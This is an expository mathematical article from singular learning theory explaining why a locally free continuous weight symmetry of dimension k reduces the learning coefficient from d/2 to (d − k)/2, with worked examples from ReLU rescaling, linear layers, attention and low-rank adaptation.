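# Why a freely acting continuous weight symmetry lowers the learning coefficient by half its orbit dimension

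## The learning coefficient and where the factor of one half comes from

The learning coefficient λ measures how many parameters a statistical model effectively uses near a solution. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe began around 2000 to treat models, such as neural networks, whose best-fitting parameters do not form a single isolated point. For an ordinary model with d parameters, λ equals d/2. It is smaller when some changes to the parameters don't affect the model's predictions, or change them unusually slowly.

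A continuous symmetry of the weights is the simplest source of such changes. A model that multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b depends only on the product ab, so multiplying a by any nonzero factor and dividing b by the same factor leaves the model unchanged. Its solutions form curves. When a symmetry generates a k-dimensional set of equivalent weights, and nothing else about the loss is degenerate, λ drops from d/2 to (d − k)/2. The factor of one half in both formulas arises because a loss is usually quadratic near its minimum, as most of this section explains.

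### The loss and the set where it vanishes

Let w = (w₁, …, w_d) be the weights, q the distribution that generates the data, and p(x|w) the distribution that the model assigns to the data at weights w. The population loss L(w) = −∫ q(x) log p(x|w) dx is the average negative log-likelihood over an unlimited supply of data. Pick a minimiser w₀ and set

K(w) = L(w) − L(w₀).

K is zero at the solutions and positive everywhere else. If q is realisable, meaning the model can reproduce it exactly, K is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from q to the model, the standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. In regression with Gaussian noise of unit variance, K is half the mean squared difference between the model's function and the true one.

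Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, calls q regular for the model if the minimiser of L is unique and the Hessian of L (the matrix of second derivatives) is positive definite there, and singular otherwise. Singular cases are the norm in machine learning and include mixture models, matrix factorisations, hidden Markov models and neural networks. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020) shows that the Hessian of K is degenerate at every true parameter for feedforward networks with ReLU activations.

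The theory assumes that K is analytic, meaning that a convergent power series represents it near each point. This excludes some smooth functions, such as exp(−1/x²) with value 0 at x = 0, which is not analytic at 0. The interval on which this function stays below ε has length 2/√(log 1/ε). This length shrinks more slowly than any positive power of ε, so no positive exponent describes the rate.

### The volume law

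Let V(ε) be the volume of the set of weights with K(w) ≤ ε, inside some bounded region that contains a solution. For analytic K, as ε goes to 0,

V(ε) ≈ C ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where C is a positive constant, λ is a positive rational number and m is a whole number between 1 and d. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient and m is its multiplicity. Algebraic geometers know λ as the real log canonical threshold (RLCT). The logarithm grows so slowly that λ is also the limit of log V(ε) / log ε, which makes it a kind of dimension. A small λ means that near-solutions are plentiful.

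Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) interpret the learning coefficient λ in terms of bits in *The Local Learning Coefficient*. Specifying a set of weights that occupies a fraction V of the region takes −log₂ V bits, so when m = 1, each halving of an already small tolerance ε requires λ more bits.

### One half for each constrained direction

Start with K(w) = c₁w₁² + … + c_d w_d², all coefficients positive. Substitute wᵢ = √(ε/cᵢ) uᵢ in each coordinate. The condition K ≤ ε becomes u₁² + … + u_d² ≤ 1, which is the unit ball, and its volume ω_d has nothing to do with ε. Each substitution multiplies the volume by √(ε/cᵢ), so

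V(ε) = ω_d ε^(d/2) / √(c₁ ⋯ c_d).

The loss grows as the square of the displacement, so a tolerance of ε allows a displacement of order ε^(1/2) in each of the d directions. The allowed volume is therefore of order ε^(d/2), which gives λ = d/2 and m = 1.

Now suppose only the first d′ coordinates appear in K. The other d − d′ coordinates still range over their whole interval however small ε becomes, so they multiply V by a constant and add nothing to the exponent. Therefore λ = d′/2. Murfet and colleagues carry out this calculation. They call such simple cases minimally singular and describe λ in these cases as half the number of directions normal to the solution set.

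The exponent λ is the same for a general K with a positive definite Hessian H, even though K is not exactly a sum of squares. Rotating the axes to the eigenvectors of H makes the quadratic part a sum of squares, with each cᵢ half an eigenvalue. Close to w₀, the cubic and higher terms are small compared with the quadratic part, so K lies between half and twice that part. Changing K by a bounded factor is equivalent to changing ε by a bounded factor, which can change C but not λ.

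The curvatures affect only C, so a bowl with eigenvalue 10⁻⁶ has the same λ as a bowl with eigenvalue 1. But λ describes only the limit as ε → 0. If the loss is 10⁻⁶ x² and x runs from −1 to 1, every x satisfies K ≤ ε when ε ≥ 10⁻⁶, so in that range the direction is indistinguishable from a free one.

### Small cases worked out

The table gives the volume for five losses, with each variable running from −1 to 1 and ε small.

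| K | d | V(ε) | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 1 | 2 ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 1 |
| x², in variables (x, t) | 2 | 4 ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 1 |
| x² + y² | 2 | π ε | 1 | 1 |
| x⁴ | 1 | 2 ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 1 |
| x²y² | 2 | 2 ε^(1/2) (log(1/ε) + 2) | 1/2 | 2 |

The second row adds a free variable t to the first, which doubles the volume but doesn't change the exponent. The solution set in the second row is a line, and λ is 1/2, whereas d/2 is 1. A symmetry produces the same pattern.

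The row for x⁴ shows that a direction can have zero second derivative at the solution without being free. The second derivative of x⁴ is 12x², which is zero there, so the Hessian at that point does not distinguish x⁴ from a direction in which the loss is perfectly flat. But a tolerance of ε allows a displacement of ε^(1/4), and λ is 1/4. The introductory post *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks* makes the related point that counting effective parameters by the rank of the Hessian would sometimes give zero for a loss that is not identically zero.

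For K = x²y², the solutions are the two coordinate axes, and the condition K ≤ ε is |xy| ≤ √ε. In the quadrant where both variables are positive, every y satisfies this when x ≤ √ε, and for larger x, y can be at most √ε/x. The area in that quadrant is √ε + √ε ∫_{√ε}^1 dx/x = √ε (1 + ½ log(1/ε)). Multiplying by four for the four quadrants gives the entry in the table. The logarithm comes from the point where the axes cross. Near a point away from the crossing, such as (0, ½), K is close to x²/4 and the local area scales as ε^(1/2), without a logarithm.

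Monomials like these are less special than they look. Heisuke Hironaka's theorem on the resolution of singularities, from 1964, guarantees for any analytic K a change of variables w = g(u) after which, in each of finitely many coordinate patches,

K = u₁^(2k₁) ⋯ u_d^(2k_d), with Jacobian determinant b(u) |u₁^h₁ ⋯ u_d^h_d| and b positive.

The learning coefficient λ is then the smallest value of (hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ) over all coordinates and patches, and m is the largest number of coordinates in a single patch that attain it. The ratio counts as infinite when kⱼ = 0, so a free direction never attains the minimum. For x²y², both ratios are 1/2, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. For x²y⁴, an example in Lau and colleagues, the ratios are 1/2 and 1/4, so λ = 1/4 and m = 1.

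A sum of squares is not a monomial, so the formula applies only after a change of coordinates. Substituting w₁ = u and wᵢ = u vᵢ for the other coordinates turns the sum into u²(1 + v₂² + … + v_d²), with Jacobian |u|^(d−1). The bracket is positive and does not affect the ratio, which is (d − 1 + 1)/2 = d/2. The number of directions comes from the Jacobian, and the division by two comes from the square. Other combinations of powers give other fractions. For example, Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, analyzes the three-weight loss (ab + c)² + a²b⁴, which comes from a small neural network, and finds λ = 3/4, whereas d/2 is 3/2.

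### Free energy and generalisation error

The name "learning coefficient" comes from two statistical quantities. One is the free energy of a sample X₁, …, Xₙ,

Fₙ = −log ∫ p(X₁|w) ⋯ p(Xₙ|w) φ(w) dw,

where φ is the prior, a density over weights fixed before any data arrive. A low free energy means that the model, prior included, assigned the sample a high probability, and Bayesian statisticians compare models by it. Watanabe proved that

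Fₙ = n Lₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + Rₙ,

with Lₙ(w₀) the average negative log-likelihood of the sample at w₀ and Rₙ a random remainder that stays bounded in probability.

If we ignore sampling noise, the integral is e^(−nL(w₀)) times ∫ e^(−nK(w)) φ(w) dw. The factor e^(−nK) is close to 1 where K is well below 1/n and negligible where K is many times 1/n, so the second integral is roughly the volume V(1/n), or C n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1). Its negative logarithm gives the λ log n and log log n terms. To control the noise in the full proof, Watanabe assumes a condition called relatively finite variance, which requires that, near the solutions, the mean of the log-likelihood ratio be at least a fixed multiple of its mean square. The condition holds whenever q is realisable or regular. Lau and colleagues concede that it is unclear how reasonable the condition is for experiments on real data.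 The volume law doesn't depend on this condition because it concerns only the function K.

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Gideon Schwarz published in 1978, scores a model by n Lₙ(ŵ) + (d/2) log n, where ŵ is the maximum-likelihood estimate. Its derivation approximates the log-likelihood near its peak by a quadratic and integrates the resulting Gaussian, which gives a factor (2π/n)^(d/2) / √(det H). If H has a zero eigenvalue, the determinant is zero and this factor is infinite, even though the true integral is finite. The region that dominates the true integral has volume of order n^(−λ) rather than n^(−d/2), so the correct penalty is λ log n. Murfet and colleagues point out that the usual argument for rejecting deep networks under BIC, that d is enormous, relies on this misuse of the Gaussian approximation.

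Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, summarises the regular case as a penalty of half a log n for every parameter. With a million samples, the penalty is about 6.9 units of log-likelihood for each constrained direction and zero for each free one.

The other quantity is the Bayes generalisation error Gₙ, the KL divergence from q to the prediction that one gets by averaging p(x|w) over the posterior. An identity in Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, connects it to the free energy: the expected value of Gₙ is the expected increase of the free energy from n to n + 1 samples, minus the entropy of q. In the realisable case the terms linear in n cancel against the entropy and leave λ (log(n + 1) − log n), which is about λ/n. The log log n term contributes only something of order 1/(n log n). Subtracting two asymptotic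 expansions is not a proof, because the remainders could differ by as much as the term of interest, but Watanabe's theory also establishes the result directly:

E[Gₙ] = λ/n + o(1/n).

When predictions are averaged over the posterior, a regular model has expected error d/(2n), and a model with smaller λ has lower expected error for the same n. A single best-fitting weight vector also has expected error of order 1/n, but according to Murfet and colleagues the coefficient of 1/n is generally larger than λ in singular models. So λ/n does not generally give the test error of a network trained by gradient descent.

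### One solution or all of them

The exponent depends on the region in which V(ε) counts weights. If the region is the whole parameter space, the exponent is the global learning coefficient. Lau and colleagues instead count only the weights in a closed ball around one solution w*, small enough that no point in it has lower loss than w*. The exponent is then the local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ(w*), and it has its own multiplicity m(w*).

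The global coefficient is the minimum of the local ones because the total volume is a finite sum of local pieces, and the piece with the smallest exponent dominates as ε shrinks. If two pieces tie on λ, the one with the larger m dominates. Lin (2010), in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*, gives a proof. For example, K(x) = x²(x − 1)⁴ has two solutions, 0 and 1. Near 0 it behaves like x², so the LLC there is 1/2. Near 1 it behaves like (x − 1)⁴, so the LLC there is 1/4, which is also the global value. At ε = 10⁻⁸, the near-solutions around 1 occupy about a hundred times the length of those around 0.

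A training run may end at either solution, and if it ends at 0, the global value 1/4 is the coefficient at the other solution. Work on trained networks therefore uses the LLC, which Lau and colleagues estimate by sampling weights near w*.

The ball around the solution has to be small, because a larger one can include a more singular point. For K = x²y² and the solution (0, 1/10), a ball of radius 1/2 contains the origin, where the two lines of solutions cross, and the crossing gives m = 2 and so a logarithmic factor. A ball of radius 1/20 excludes the origin and gives m = 1. The solution should also lie in the interior of the parameter space, because at the boundary the threshold can depend on the shape of the region. Lin computes the threshold of xy² over two triangles that each have a corner at the origin, and gets 2/3 for one and 1/2 for the other.

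### Two rules for computing λ

**Changes of coordinates.** An analytic change of coordinates w = g(u) near a solution, with an analytic inverse, leaves the λ and m of K unchanged. Lau and colleagues give a short proof. A volume in w is an integral over u of the absolute value of the Jacobian determinant, which lies between two positive constants near the solution. The two volumes differ by at most a constant factor, so only C can change. For the same reason, a smooth prior that is positive at the solution does not affect λ.

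The rule lets us straighten a curved solution set. The loss (x + t²)² vanishes along a parabola and depends on both variables. In the coordinates u = x + t² and t, it becomes u², which does not depend on t, so λ = 1/2. A change of coordinates can, however, change the eigenvalues of the Hessian. For example, substituting x = 10y turns the loss x² into 100y², which multiplies the second derivative by 100 but leaves λ at 1/2.

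The inverse must be analytic too. The map x = u³ is analytic and one-to-one, but its inverse is not differentiable at 0. Under this map, x² becomes u⁶, and omitting the Jacobian would give λ = 1/6. Including the Jacobian 3u² gives λ = (2 + 1)/6 = 1/2, the same value as in the original coordinate.

If K(u, v) = K₁(u) + K₂(v), where K₁ and K₂ share no variables, then λ = λ₁ + λ₂ and m = m₁ + m₂ − 1. Lin proves this by factorising an integral. Since e^(−n(K₁ + K₂)) is a product, its integral over u and v is the product of an integral over u and an integral over v. The logarithms of these integrals add, so their coefficients of log n and log log n add too. Lin's thresholds for systems of equations are twice the λ used here.

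The rule requires the variables to be separate. For example, adding x² to itself gives 2x², whose coefficient is 1/2, not 1. For d squares in d different variables, the rule gives a sum of d halves, which matches the earlier calculation. A function that is identically zero contributes 0, because its integral does not change with n. Ferry, Monod and Yano (2026) use the same convention in *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation* when they split a loss into regular directions and a remainder. So the loss x² + y⁴, as a function of x, y and a free variable t, has λ = 1/2 + 1/4 + 0 = 3/4.

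## What it means for a weight symmetry to act freely

When the loss is x² and the variables are (x, t), the only free direction is the t-axis, so free directions are easy to count. The free directions that a symmetry produces usually curve through weight space and change many weights at once. The set of weights that the symmetry reaches from one solution has dimension k, which often equals the dimension of the symmetry group but is smaller at some weight settings.

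### Orbits and infinitesimal directions

A continuous symmetry of the weights is a group G of transformations of weight space, depending smoothly on one or more real parameters, that leaves K unchanged. Write g·w for the weights that the transformation g produces from w. The condition is

K(g·w) = K(w) for every g in G and every w.

The dimension of G is the number of real parameters needed to specify one of its elements.

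Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, distinguish symmetries that preserve the network's output on every input from those that preserve only the loss. The first kind follows from the architecture and leaves K unchanged whatever the data. The second kind may depend on the data. For example, moving an amount s from one input's weight to another's in a linear model leaves K unchanged, but only if the two inputs are always equal. The definition above covers both kinds.

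The model that multiplies its input by a and then by b has the symmetry

t·(a, b) = (ta, b/t), with t > 0.

Here G is the one-dimensional group of positive numbers under multiplication. The orbit of a weight setting is the set of all points that G can move it to. If a and b are both nonzero, the orbit of (a, b) is one branch of a hyperbola on which ab is constant. The orbit of a point on an axis, such as (3, 0), is the half of the axis that contains it, excluding the origin. The origin does not move, so it is an orbit by itself. If the true product is 1, K is proportional to (ab − 1)² and is zero exactly on the two branches of ab = 1.

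The infinitesimal direction of a symmetry at a point is the direction in which the symmetry starts to move that point. Setting t = e^s and differentiating (e^s a, e^(−s) b) at s = 0 gives the direction (a, −b) at (a, b). The product ab has zero derivative in this direction, since b·a + a·(−b) = 0. In general, each curve of group elements that starts at the identity gives an infinitesimal direction at w. Differentiating K(g·w) = K(w) along the curve shows that the gradient of K is perpendicular to that direction at every w, whether or not w is a solution.

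### Stabilisers and the dimension of an orbit

The stabiliser of w, written G_w, is the set of group elements that leave w where it is. In the hyperbola picture it contains only t = 1 at every point except the origin, where it is the whole group. The dimensions satisfy

dim(orbit of w) = dim G − dim G_w.

The rule follows from linear algebra. The tangent directions at the identity of G form a vector space of dimension dim G, the Lie algebra of G. A linear map sends each one to the direction in which it moves w. The image of this map is the tangent space of the orbit, and its kernel is the Lie algebra of G_w, which consists of the directions that don't move w to first order. By the rank-nullity theorem, the orbit has dimension dim G − dim G_w. Alexandrino and Bettiol (2015) prove the corresponding global statement in *Proper and Isometric Actions*: the orbit is a smooth one-to-one image of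 G/G_w, the quotient that identifies elements of G when they differ by an element of G_w.

Rotations of three-dimensional space illustrate the rule. They form a group of dimension 3. The rotations that fix a given nonzero point are those about the axis through it, and they form a group of dimension 1. The point's orbit therefore has dimension 2 and is the sphere through that point, centred at the origin. Every rotation fixes the origin, so its stabiliser has dimension 3 and its orbit has dimension 0.

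As Alexandrino and Bettiol note, the orbits near w have at least the dimension of the orbit through w, because a small enough change in a matrix cannot lower its rank. So if the infinitesimal directions are linearly independent at a solution w*, they remain so throughout some ball around it.

A finite symmetry, such as permuting hidden units, sends each weight setting to only finitely many others. It therefore creates no flat direction and leaves λ unchanged, as Varadarajan, More and colleagues (2026) observe in *Symmetries and Singularities*.

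### Four symmetries of networks

In the table, u and β are a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias, and v is its vector of outgoing weights. The matrix W₁ maps into a hidden space of width h, and the matrix W₂ maps out of it. Their ranks are r₁ and r₂, and s is the dimension of the space spanned by the columns of W₁ and the rows of W₂ together.

| Symmetry | Dimension of the group | Infinitesimal direction | Orbit dimension | Not free where |
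|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a constant to every softmax bias | 1 | (1, …, 1) on the biases | 1 | nowhere |
| (u, β, v) → (tu, tβ, v/t), t > 0 | 1 | (u, β, −v) | 1, or 0 at a fixed point | u, β and v are all zero |
| (W₁, W₂) → (RW₁, W₂R⁻¹), R a rotation or reflection | h(h − 1)/2 | (XW₁, −W₂X), X antisymmetric | s(2h − s − 1)/2 | s < h |
| (W₁, W₂) → (gW₁, W₂g⁻¹), g invertible | h² | (XW₁, −W₂X), any X | h² − (h − r₁)(h − r₂) | r₁ and r₂ are both below h |

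A softmax layer turns a list of scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the sum. Adding the same constant c to every bias adds c to every score, which multiplies the numerator and denominator by e^c and leaves the probabilities unchanged. The orbits are parallel straight lines, and the action is free everywhere because b + c = b only when c = 0. Zhao and colleagues describe the same symmetry for the weights that feed the softmax, where adding one vector to every class's weight vector shifts all the scores equally. With n input features, this group has dimension n and also acts freely everywhere.

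**Rescaling a ReLU unit.** The ReLU function keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so multiplying a unit's incoming weights u by t > 0 multiplies its output by t. Dividing its outgoing weights v by t cancels this change. This is the hyperbola example with the vectors u and v in place of a and b. If only one of them is zero, rescaling still moves the other, so the action is free unless both are zero. In a layer with many ReLU units, each unit has its own scale factor, and the orbit dimension is the number of units with at least one nonzero weight.

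If a ReLU unit never activates on the data but its weights are all nonzero, the rescaling still acts freely. However, the loss near such a point doesn't depend on the unit's weights at all, so many directions besides the rescaling one leave the loss unchanged.

**Rotating a hidden space.** A radial activation multiplies a hidden vector z by a number that depends only on its length, so it commutes with rotations and reflections. Zhao and colleagues list these activations among their examples. Rotating the vectors that enter the layer and undoing the rotation after the activation therefore leaves the network's output unchanged. A rotation or reflection R leaves the weights themselves unchanged exactly when it fixes every column of W₁ and every row of W₂. If these vectors span s dimensions, R can act only on the h − s dimensions perpendicular to them, so the stabiliser has dimension (h − s)(h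 − s − 1)/2. Subtracting this from h(h − 1)/2, the dimension of the full group, gives the orbit dimension in the table. When h = 3 and the vectors all lie along one line, s = 1 and the orbit has dimension 2, like the sphere above.

Without an activation between the layers, the network depends only on the product W₂W₁, so replacing W₁ with gW₁ and W₂ with W₂g⁻¹ changes nothing for any invertible h × h matrix g. The stabiliser consists of the g that satisfy gW₁ = W₁ and W₂g⁻¹ = W₂. Writing g = I + N turns these conditions into NW₁ = 0 and W₂N = 0. The first means that N vanishes on the column space of W₁, which has dimension r₁, the rank of W₁. The second means that N takes its values in the kernel of W₂, which has dimension h − r₂, where r₂ is the rank of W₂. Such matrices N form a space of dimension (h − r₁)(h − r₂), so the action is free if either factor has rank h. With h = 1 this reduces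 to the hyperbola picture, where freeness fails only if both numbers are zero.

The same symmetry occurs in transformer attention layers, where the attention scores depend on a query matrix A and a key matrix B only through ABᵀ. Varadarajan and colleagues study it for an attention layer that learns to match a fixed teacher. If the teacher's product has rank r < h and the h − r unused columns of A and B are zero, the stabiliser is the group of invertible matrices of size h − r, so the orbit has dimension h² − (h − r)² = r(2h − r). For h = 64 and r = 60, the orbit has dimension 4080 and the group has dimension 4096. Varadarajan and colleagues point out that subtracting the full group dimension from the parameter count would be wrong at such points, where λ also needs a separate calculation.

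### Free and locally free

An action is free if every stabiliser contains only the identity. It is locally free if every stabiliser is discrete, meaning that its elements are isolated. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Geometric Invariant Theory* gives an equivalent condition for local freeness, that the Lie algebra of every stabiliser is zero. In both cases the stabilisers have dimension 0, so every orbit has the same dimension as the group.

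We can make the hyperbola symmetry locally free but not free by relabeling its elements. Let any nonzero number t act by (a, b) → (t²a, b/t²). Then t = −1 fixes every point. The orbits and K are the same as before, so this failure of freeness cannot affect λ. The rotation example contains a more natural case. If h = 3 and the vectors in use span a plane, the reflection in that plane fixes all of them, and no other element except the identity does. The orbit still has dimension 3, as it would at a free point.

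For the learning coefficient, local freeness at w* is enough. The argument uses a small surface S of dimension d − k that crosses the orbit of w* at w*. Nearby weights are written as g·s, where g is a group element close to the identity and s is a point of S. By the inverse function theorem, g and s give valid coordinates near w* if the derivative of the map (g, s) → g·s is invertible when g is the identity and s = w*. This requires the infinitesimal directions at w* to be linearly independent and, together with the tangent directions of S, to span the weight space. Group elements far from the identity may fix w* or move it to another point of S, but this does not affect the validity of the coordinates near w*.

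"Locally free near the solution" is a weaker condition than the free action commonly said to be needed for a symmetry's dimension to count in full, and it is closer to what the calculation uses. The hyperbola symmetry fixes the origin, so it does not act freely on the plane, but this does not matter for a solution such as (2, ½).

### Properness and the space of orbits

Local coordinates don't guarantee that the set of all orbits is a reasonable space. That also requires the action to be proper. Alexandrino and Bettiol define a test using sequences. The action is proper if, whenever the points wₙ and gₙ·wₙ both converge, some subsequence of the group elements gₙ converges in G. Roughly, an element far out in the group has to move points far away. Compact groups, such as the rotations, always pass this test. If an action is both free and proper, the orbit space is a smooth manifold of dimension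 d − dim G.

Removing the origin makes the hyperbola symmetry free, but it still fails the test. Let wₙ = (1, 1/n) and tₙ = 1/n. The points converge to (1, 0) and their images (1/n, 1) converge to (0, 1), but tₙ tends to 0, which isn't in the group. This happens because the hyperbola ab = 1/n passes close to both half-axes. The two half-axes are different orbits, yet every neighbourhood of one in the orbit space overlaps every neighbourhood of the other, which cannot happen in a manifold as usually defined. A continuous function that is constant on orbits must also take the same value on both. If we keep only the points with a > 0, the action becomes proper, and each orbit has its own value of ab.

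A flow on a torus gives a more extreme failure. Take the unit square with opposite edges glued together, and let each real number t move the point (x, y) to (x + t, y + αt), with α irrational. To return to its starting point, a point would need t and αt both to be whole numbers, which happens only for t = 0. So the action is free. But each orbit winds around the torus forever and, as Alexandrino and Bettiol explain, comes arbitrarily close to every point. A continuous function that is constant along one orbit is therefore constant on the whole torus. (For rational α, the orbits are closed circles, and non-constant invariant functions exist.)

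If K has this symmetry and a zero, it must be identically zero, so λ = 0, whereas (d − k)/2 with d = 2 and k = 1 gives 1/2. The local coordinates are still valid here, but the formula also requires that the loss have no other degeneracy, and K also vanishes on every short segment that crosses the orbits. A continuous K with this symmetry is unchanged by every translation of the torus. Using the full group of translations, which has dimension 2, gives the correct value, (2 − 2)/2 = 0.

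The same thing can happen in an ordinary weight space. Suppose a one-parameter symmetry rotates one pair of weights, z₁, at speed 1 and another pair, z₂, at speed α. A continuous invariant loss can depend only on the lengths |z₁| and |z₂|, so it has two independent rotation symmetries even if only the combined rotation was specified. For the loss (|z₁|² − 1)² + (|z₂|² − 1)², λ is (4 − 2)/2 = 1.

### The regular part of a shallow network's parameter space

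Dong and Cheng (2026), in *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks*, construct an orbit space for networks with one hidden layer. Their network computes

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x) + … + a_hσ(w_h·x),

where x has n entries and σ is positively homogeneous of degree p, meaning that σ(cz) = c^p σ(z) for c > 0. ReLU has degree 1 and the square function has degree 2. The group consists of permutations of the h units together with a separate rescaling (aᵢ, wᵢ) → (c^(−p) aᵢ, c wᵢ) for each. Permutations contribute no infinitesimal directions, and the rescaling of unit i contributes (−p aᵢ, wᵢ).

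They call a weight setting regular if the group acts locally freely there and the only directions that leave f unchanged to first order are those tangent to the orbit. They show that on a set of regular points where the action is also proper, the orbit space is a smooth manifold and nearby orbits correspond to different functions. The network has h(n + 1) weights and the orbits have dimension h, so the manifold has dimension hn. To calculate on it, one can rescale every wᵢ to length 1 and absorb the scale into aᵢ, which leaves only the permutation symmetries.

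The theorem that Dong and Cheng rely on requires a free action, but they assume only a locally free one, which can produce corners in the orbit space. For example, reflecting a line about 0 is a locally free and proper action of a two-element group, and its orbit space is a half-line. Their condition on first-order directions excludes the points where this could happen. If a permutation combined with rescalings fixes the weights, then two units are rescaled copies of each other, say with w₁ = c w₂ ≠ 0. Raising a₁ by a small amount and lowering a₂ by c^p times that amount leaves f unchanged, but this isn't an orbit direction because no wᵢ changes. Such points are therefore not regular.

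They also list aᵢ = 0 and wᵢ = 0 as separate cases that enlarge the stabiliser, but as with the ReLU unit, it grows only when both vanish. If aᵢ = 0 alone and n is at least 2, the point is still not regular, because changing wᵢ in any direction leaves f unchanged and rescaling accounts for only one of those directions.

The two conditions for regularity do not imply properness. A single linear unit with one input, f(x) = awx, satisfies both conditions everywhere except the origin, but its orbit space has the overlapping half-axes described above. Dong and Cheng assume that the action is proper on the entire parameter space when they describe its orbit space as a collection of smooth pieces. This assumption fails for their group, because every stabiliser of a proper action is compact, and a unit whose weights are all zero is fixed by every positive scale factor. Their result for the regular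 part does not depend on that assumption.

The definition of regularity also presupposes that G contains all the continuous symmetries. With the activation σ(z) = z², the network depends only on the symmetric matrix Q = Σ aᵢwᵢwᵢᵀ, which Dong and Cheng use to represent the quotient. If a₁ = a₂ = 1, the rotation w₁ → cos θ w₁ + sin θ w₂, w₂ → −sin θ w₁ + cos θ w₂ preserves Q, but it is neither a rescaling nor a permutation. A similar mixing exists for other values of a₁ and a₂, so a quadratic network with two or more units has no regular points if G contains only rescalings and permutations. With two units and two inputs, there are six weights and Q has three independent entries, so at a typical point three independent directions leave Q unchanged. Two come from rescaling and one from mixing, which makes k equal to 3.

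Graziani (2026), in *Exceptional Singularities in Polynomial Neural Networks*, studies networks of any depth with power activations over the complex numbers. Graziani calls the weights full if every weight matrix has the largest possible rank, every hidden unit has nonzero incoming and outgoing weights, and no two units in a layer have proportional incoming weights. Permutations and rescalings act freely on the full weights. To prove this, start with the first weight matrix, where each group element sends every row to a multiple of some row. An element that fixes the matrix cannot permute the rows, because no two are proportional, or rescale them, because none is zero. The same reasoning then applies to each later layer in turn. The orbits are also closed, and in this algebraic setting the quotient is smooth, and its dimension is the dimension of the parameter space minus that of the group.

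Even on this well-behaved part, different orbits can compute the same function. Graziani's smallest example has two inputs, two hidden layers of two units with squared activations, and two outputs. It has 12 weights and a symmetry group of dimension 4, so the quotient has dimension 8. Exactly three separate orbits, all full, compute the function with outputs (x² + y²)² and (x² − y²)². A small enough ball around a weight setting on one of these orbits contains no points of the other two, so they don't affect the local learning coefficient there.

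## The argument that k orbit directions count as k removed parameters

Near a solution w* where the symmetry acts locally freely, we can choose coordinates (x, t) for the weights so that the k coordinates t vary along the orbits and the d − k coordinates x vary from one orbit to another. K is constant on orbits, so it depends only on x. The set of weights with K ≤ ε is then the product of a set of x values that shrinks with ε and a fixed set of t values. Therefore λ is the learning coefficient of the slice function κ, which has only d − k variables.

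### The premises

The argument assumes four things:

- K is analytic near w*, is never negative there, and is zero at w*.
- K is invariant: K(g·w) = K(w) for every w near w* and every group element g near the identity.
- The action is locally free at w*, so the k infinitesimal directions of the symmetry are linearly independent there.
- The prior density φ is smooth and positive at w*.

All four concern only a small neighbourhood of w*, so the action need not be proper or free elsewhere.

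### Straightening the orbits

Let v₁, …, v_k be the infinitesimal directions at w*. The corresponding directions at nearby weight settings are also independent, so every orbit near w* has dimension k. Let E be a linear space of dimension d − k that shares no nonzero vector with the span of v₁, …, v_k. The slice S is the flat piece w* + E, and κ(x) = K(w* + x) for x in E.

Write g(t) = exp(t₁X₁ + … + t_kX_k), where Xᵢ is the Lie algebra element that produces vᵢ. This is the group element that one reaches by starting at the identity and following the direction t₁X₁ + … + t_kX_k for one unit of time. Define

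Φ(t, x) = g(t)·(w* + x).

The map Φ starts at a point of the slice and slides it along its orbit. Its derivative at t = 0, x = 0 sends (t, x) to t₁v₁ + … + t_kv_k + x, which is zero only if t and x are both zero, because the vᵢ are independent and E shares no nonzero vector with their span. By the inverse function theorem, (t, x) are therefore valid coordinates near w*, and invariance gives

K(Φ(t, x)) = K(w* + x) = κ(x).

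Ferry and colleagues give this proof for low-rank adaptation, a fine-tuning method that adds a product BA of two thin matrices to a frozen weight matrix. They use the symmetry of two linear layers. When A and B both have full rank r, they change basis so that each contains an r × r identity block at the solution. Their slice then consists of the nearby pairs in which these two blocks remain equal. This imposes r² conditions, the same number as the orbit's dimension.

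Their version also covers solutions with a larger stabiliser. In that case, t ranges only over the group directions that move w*, so k is the dimension of the orbit, not of the group. The coordinates remain valid, but κ inherits the stabiliser's symmetry.

One can also look for x directly, as functions that are constant on each orbit and distinguish neighbouring orbits. *On the Asymptotics of Self-Supervised Pre-training* (2026) calls such functions descriptors and uses them as local coordinates on the quotient. For the two-weight model, ab is a descriptor wherever a and b are not both zero.

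### Integrating out the orbit coordinates

Take a small box in which each tᵢ lies between −δ and δ and x lies in a small ball. The volume of the weights in this box with K ≤ ε is

V(ε) = ∫_{κ(x) ≤ ε} ∫ |det DΦ(t, x)| dt dx.

The determinant is continuous and nonzero at w*, so on a small enough box its absolute value lies between two positive constants c₁ and c₂. Let V_κ(ε) be the volume of the x values with κ(x) ≤ ε. Then

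c₁ (2δ)^k V_κ(ε) ≤ V(ε) ≤ c₂ (2δ)^k V_κ(ε).

The two volumes differ by at most a constant factor, so they have the same exponent and the same power of the logarithm:

λ(K) = λ(κ) and m(K) = m(κ).

The local learning coefficient is defined using a ball rather than a box, but a small ball around w* contains one such box and lies inside another. A prior that is positive at w* lies between two positive constants nearby, so including it changes only c₁ and c₂.

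An example from Ferry and colleagues, with four weights A = (a₁, a₂) and B = (b₁, b₂), shows m carrying over. The data contain only two of the four entries of the product, and near the solution a₁ = b₁ = 1, a₂ = b₂ = 0, the loss lies between two multiples of (a₁b₁ − 1)² + (a₂b₂)². On the slice b₁ = 1 this becomes (a₁ − 1)² + (a₂b₂)². The two terms share no variables, so λ(κ) = 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 and m(κ) = 1 + 2 − 1 = 2, which match the values Ferry and colleagues find for the full loss.

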